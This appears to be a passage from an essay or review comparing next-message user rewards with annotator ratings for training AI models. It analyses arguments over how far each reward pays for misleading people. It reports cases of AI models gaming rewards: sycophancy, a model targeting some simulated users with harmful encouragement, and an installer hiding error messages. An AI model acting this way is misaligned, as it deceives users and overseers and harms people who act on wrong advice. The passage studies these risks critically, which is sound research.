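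A next-message score could become forward-looking in a similar way without including any predicted return. When Han and colleagues chose which reaction to train on, they checked how well each one predicted that new users would still be active in their second week. A rise of ten percentage points in the share of hearts went with 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% for thumbs-ups. They chose hearts partly because of this correlation. A developer could select keywords in the same way, and the resulting reward would favor replies associated with continued use, even though it was calculated only from the next message.

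### The argument that the step is small

With these differences in view, someone could still argue that a developer who trains on ratings changes little by adding a next-message reward:

1. Both rewards score one reply and then end the episode.
2. In both cases, a person reads the reply before producing the score, so a reply that misleads them can already earn more.
3. Replacing one reward that can pay for misleading people with another of the same kind is a small change.

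The second premise is true, and it is why ratings don't free training from incentives to influence the rater. Williams and colleagues give the argument some support, because they think many of their findings about users may also apply to annotators, who also have limited information and make mistakes. The first premise is true of a keyword score, but it settles little because it is also true of Jiang and colleagues' reward. Two rewards can have the same one-step form even if one records a reaction and the other forecasts a sale.

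The third premise is the weakest, because two rewards of the same kind can differ greatly in size. In the approval formula, the reward for misleading people depends on how often they approve wrong replies, and users may do this more or less often than annotators. Researchers could test this directly by training copies of one model on annotators' ratings and on users' next messages, then comparing the false positive rates. None of the experiments on user reactions described here did this.

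The argument is more convincing for a developer who already trains on users' clicks. The user is still the judge and has the same information, and the model has the same information about the user. The remaining questions are how well a program interprets messages and whether anyone chose the score because it is linked to later behaviour. For a developer who has used only annotators, the argument leaves out the change of judge from annotator to user.

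### A small step from an unsafe starting point

Another view is that the step may be small, but that this doesn't make it safe. The similarity would be reassuring only if rating replies were safe, and if ratings can already teach a model to mislead people, a reward that closely resembles them probably can too.

A defender of next-message rewards could reasonably answer that developers have years of experience with ratings and have built tests for the problems they know about, and that a similar reward should cause similar problems. But OpenAI was already using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings when it added a further signal from them in a GPT-4o update, and its release tests still missed the sycophancy that followed. Training can also turn a small change in the reward into a large change in behaviour.

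This view rules out approving a new reward merely because it looks like the old one. The developer would still have to measure what people approve, and whether it's true, before and after the change. The view doesn't establish that next messages are worse than ratings. It is an equally strong objection to continuing to rely on annotators alone, and it would give no reason to avoid the change if users turned out to catch more mistakes.

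### The argument that the step is large

The opposing argument is that users are in a different position from annotators. A model can tailor its influence to a user, as one did when it learned to single out 2% of simulated users for harmful encouragement. Users also act on what they read, so a tenant who wrongly believes in the thirty-day limit may lose a deposit, while an annotator who believes it loses nothing. And scoring the tenant's next message doesn't involve asking them whether the advice was good. On this view, training on users' reactions means experimenting on people's lives rather than just collecting annotators' opinions of a text.

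Part of this contrast disappears once the model is released. If annotators approve the thirty-day answer, the trained model will give it to every tenant who asks, and those tenants will lose their deposits too. But annotators see the misleading answer before tenants do, which gives the developer some chance of catching it. When the training data is users' reactions, the harm can occur while the developer is still collecting it.

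Tailoring isn't always harmful. Jin and colleagues summarized the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users and found that about 60% wanted expert-level answers while 24% wanted answers a beginner could follow, so no single style would suit both groups. Their second method generates 64 replies to a request and has a reward model pick the best and worst, given a summary of the user's preferences. The summary lets the reward model favor a clearer explanation for a beginner, but it could equally lead the model to favor a more flattering one for someone who likes flattery.

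Developers can keep the benefits while limiting what the reward can change. In Hao and colleagues' system, reactions affect only which remembered preferences go into the prompt. The assistant might recall an unhelpful preference, but it can't learn a new way of persuading people, because training doesn't change the language model. Using the same reactions to train the language model itself would be a much larger step, even if the scoring rule were the same.

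### What users can report and annotators can't

The strongest reason for scoring the user's next message is that users sometimes find out whether a reply worked. A user who asks for a program can run it on their own files and report that it crashed. An annotator who approved the same program after a few quick tests would never hear about the crash. In such cases, scoring the next message could lower the share of wrong replies that earn approval, and so weaken the incentive to mislead.

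FACA's results fit this explanation. Its largest gains came in telecom tasks, where simulated users carried out steps on their own phones and reported what happened. The larger model's success rate on one set of telecom tasks rose from 26.3% to 83.6%, although training covered only airline and retail tasks. On two of the three retail sets, the same model did slightly worse than with checked results alone. Zhao and colleagues suggest that users' reactions help when users can see the effects of the assistant's work, and that longer conversations don't help by themselves.

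Jin and colleagues found something similar in mathematics. Their simulated users pointed out the faulty step in a solution but didn't correct it. Training on the resulting rewrites raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. But these users worked from human labels that marked the faulty steps, so a persuasive solution couldn't fool them. Real students who ask for help often can't tell which step is wrong.

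The benefit also depends on when the failure appears. Users will probably complain about a program that crashes at once, but they may give thanks for one that adds up a column wrongly without any visible error. If training rewards the absence of complaints, it could favor programs that hide their errors, much as Lang and colleagues' installer gained by keeping error messages out of the log. The tenant's mistake takes two weeks to show, which is too late to be reported in the next message.
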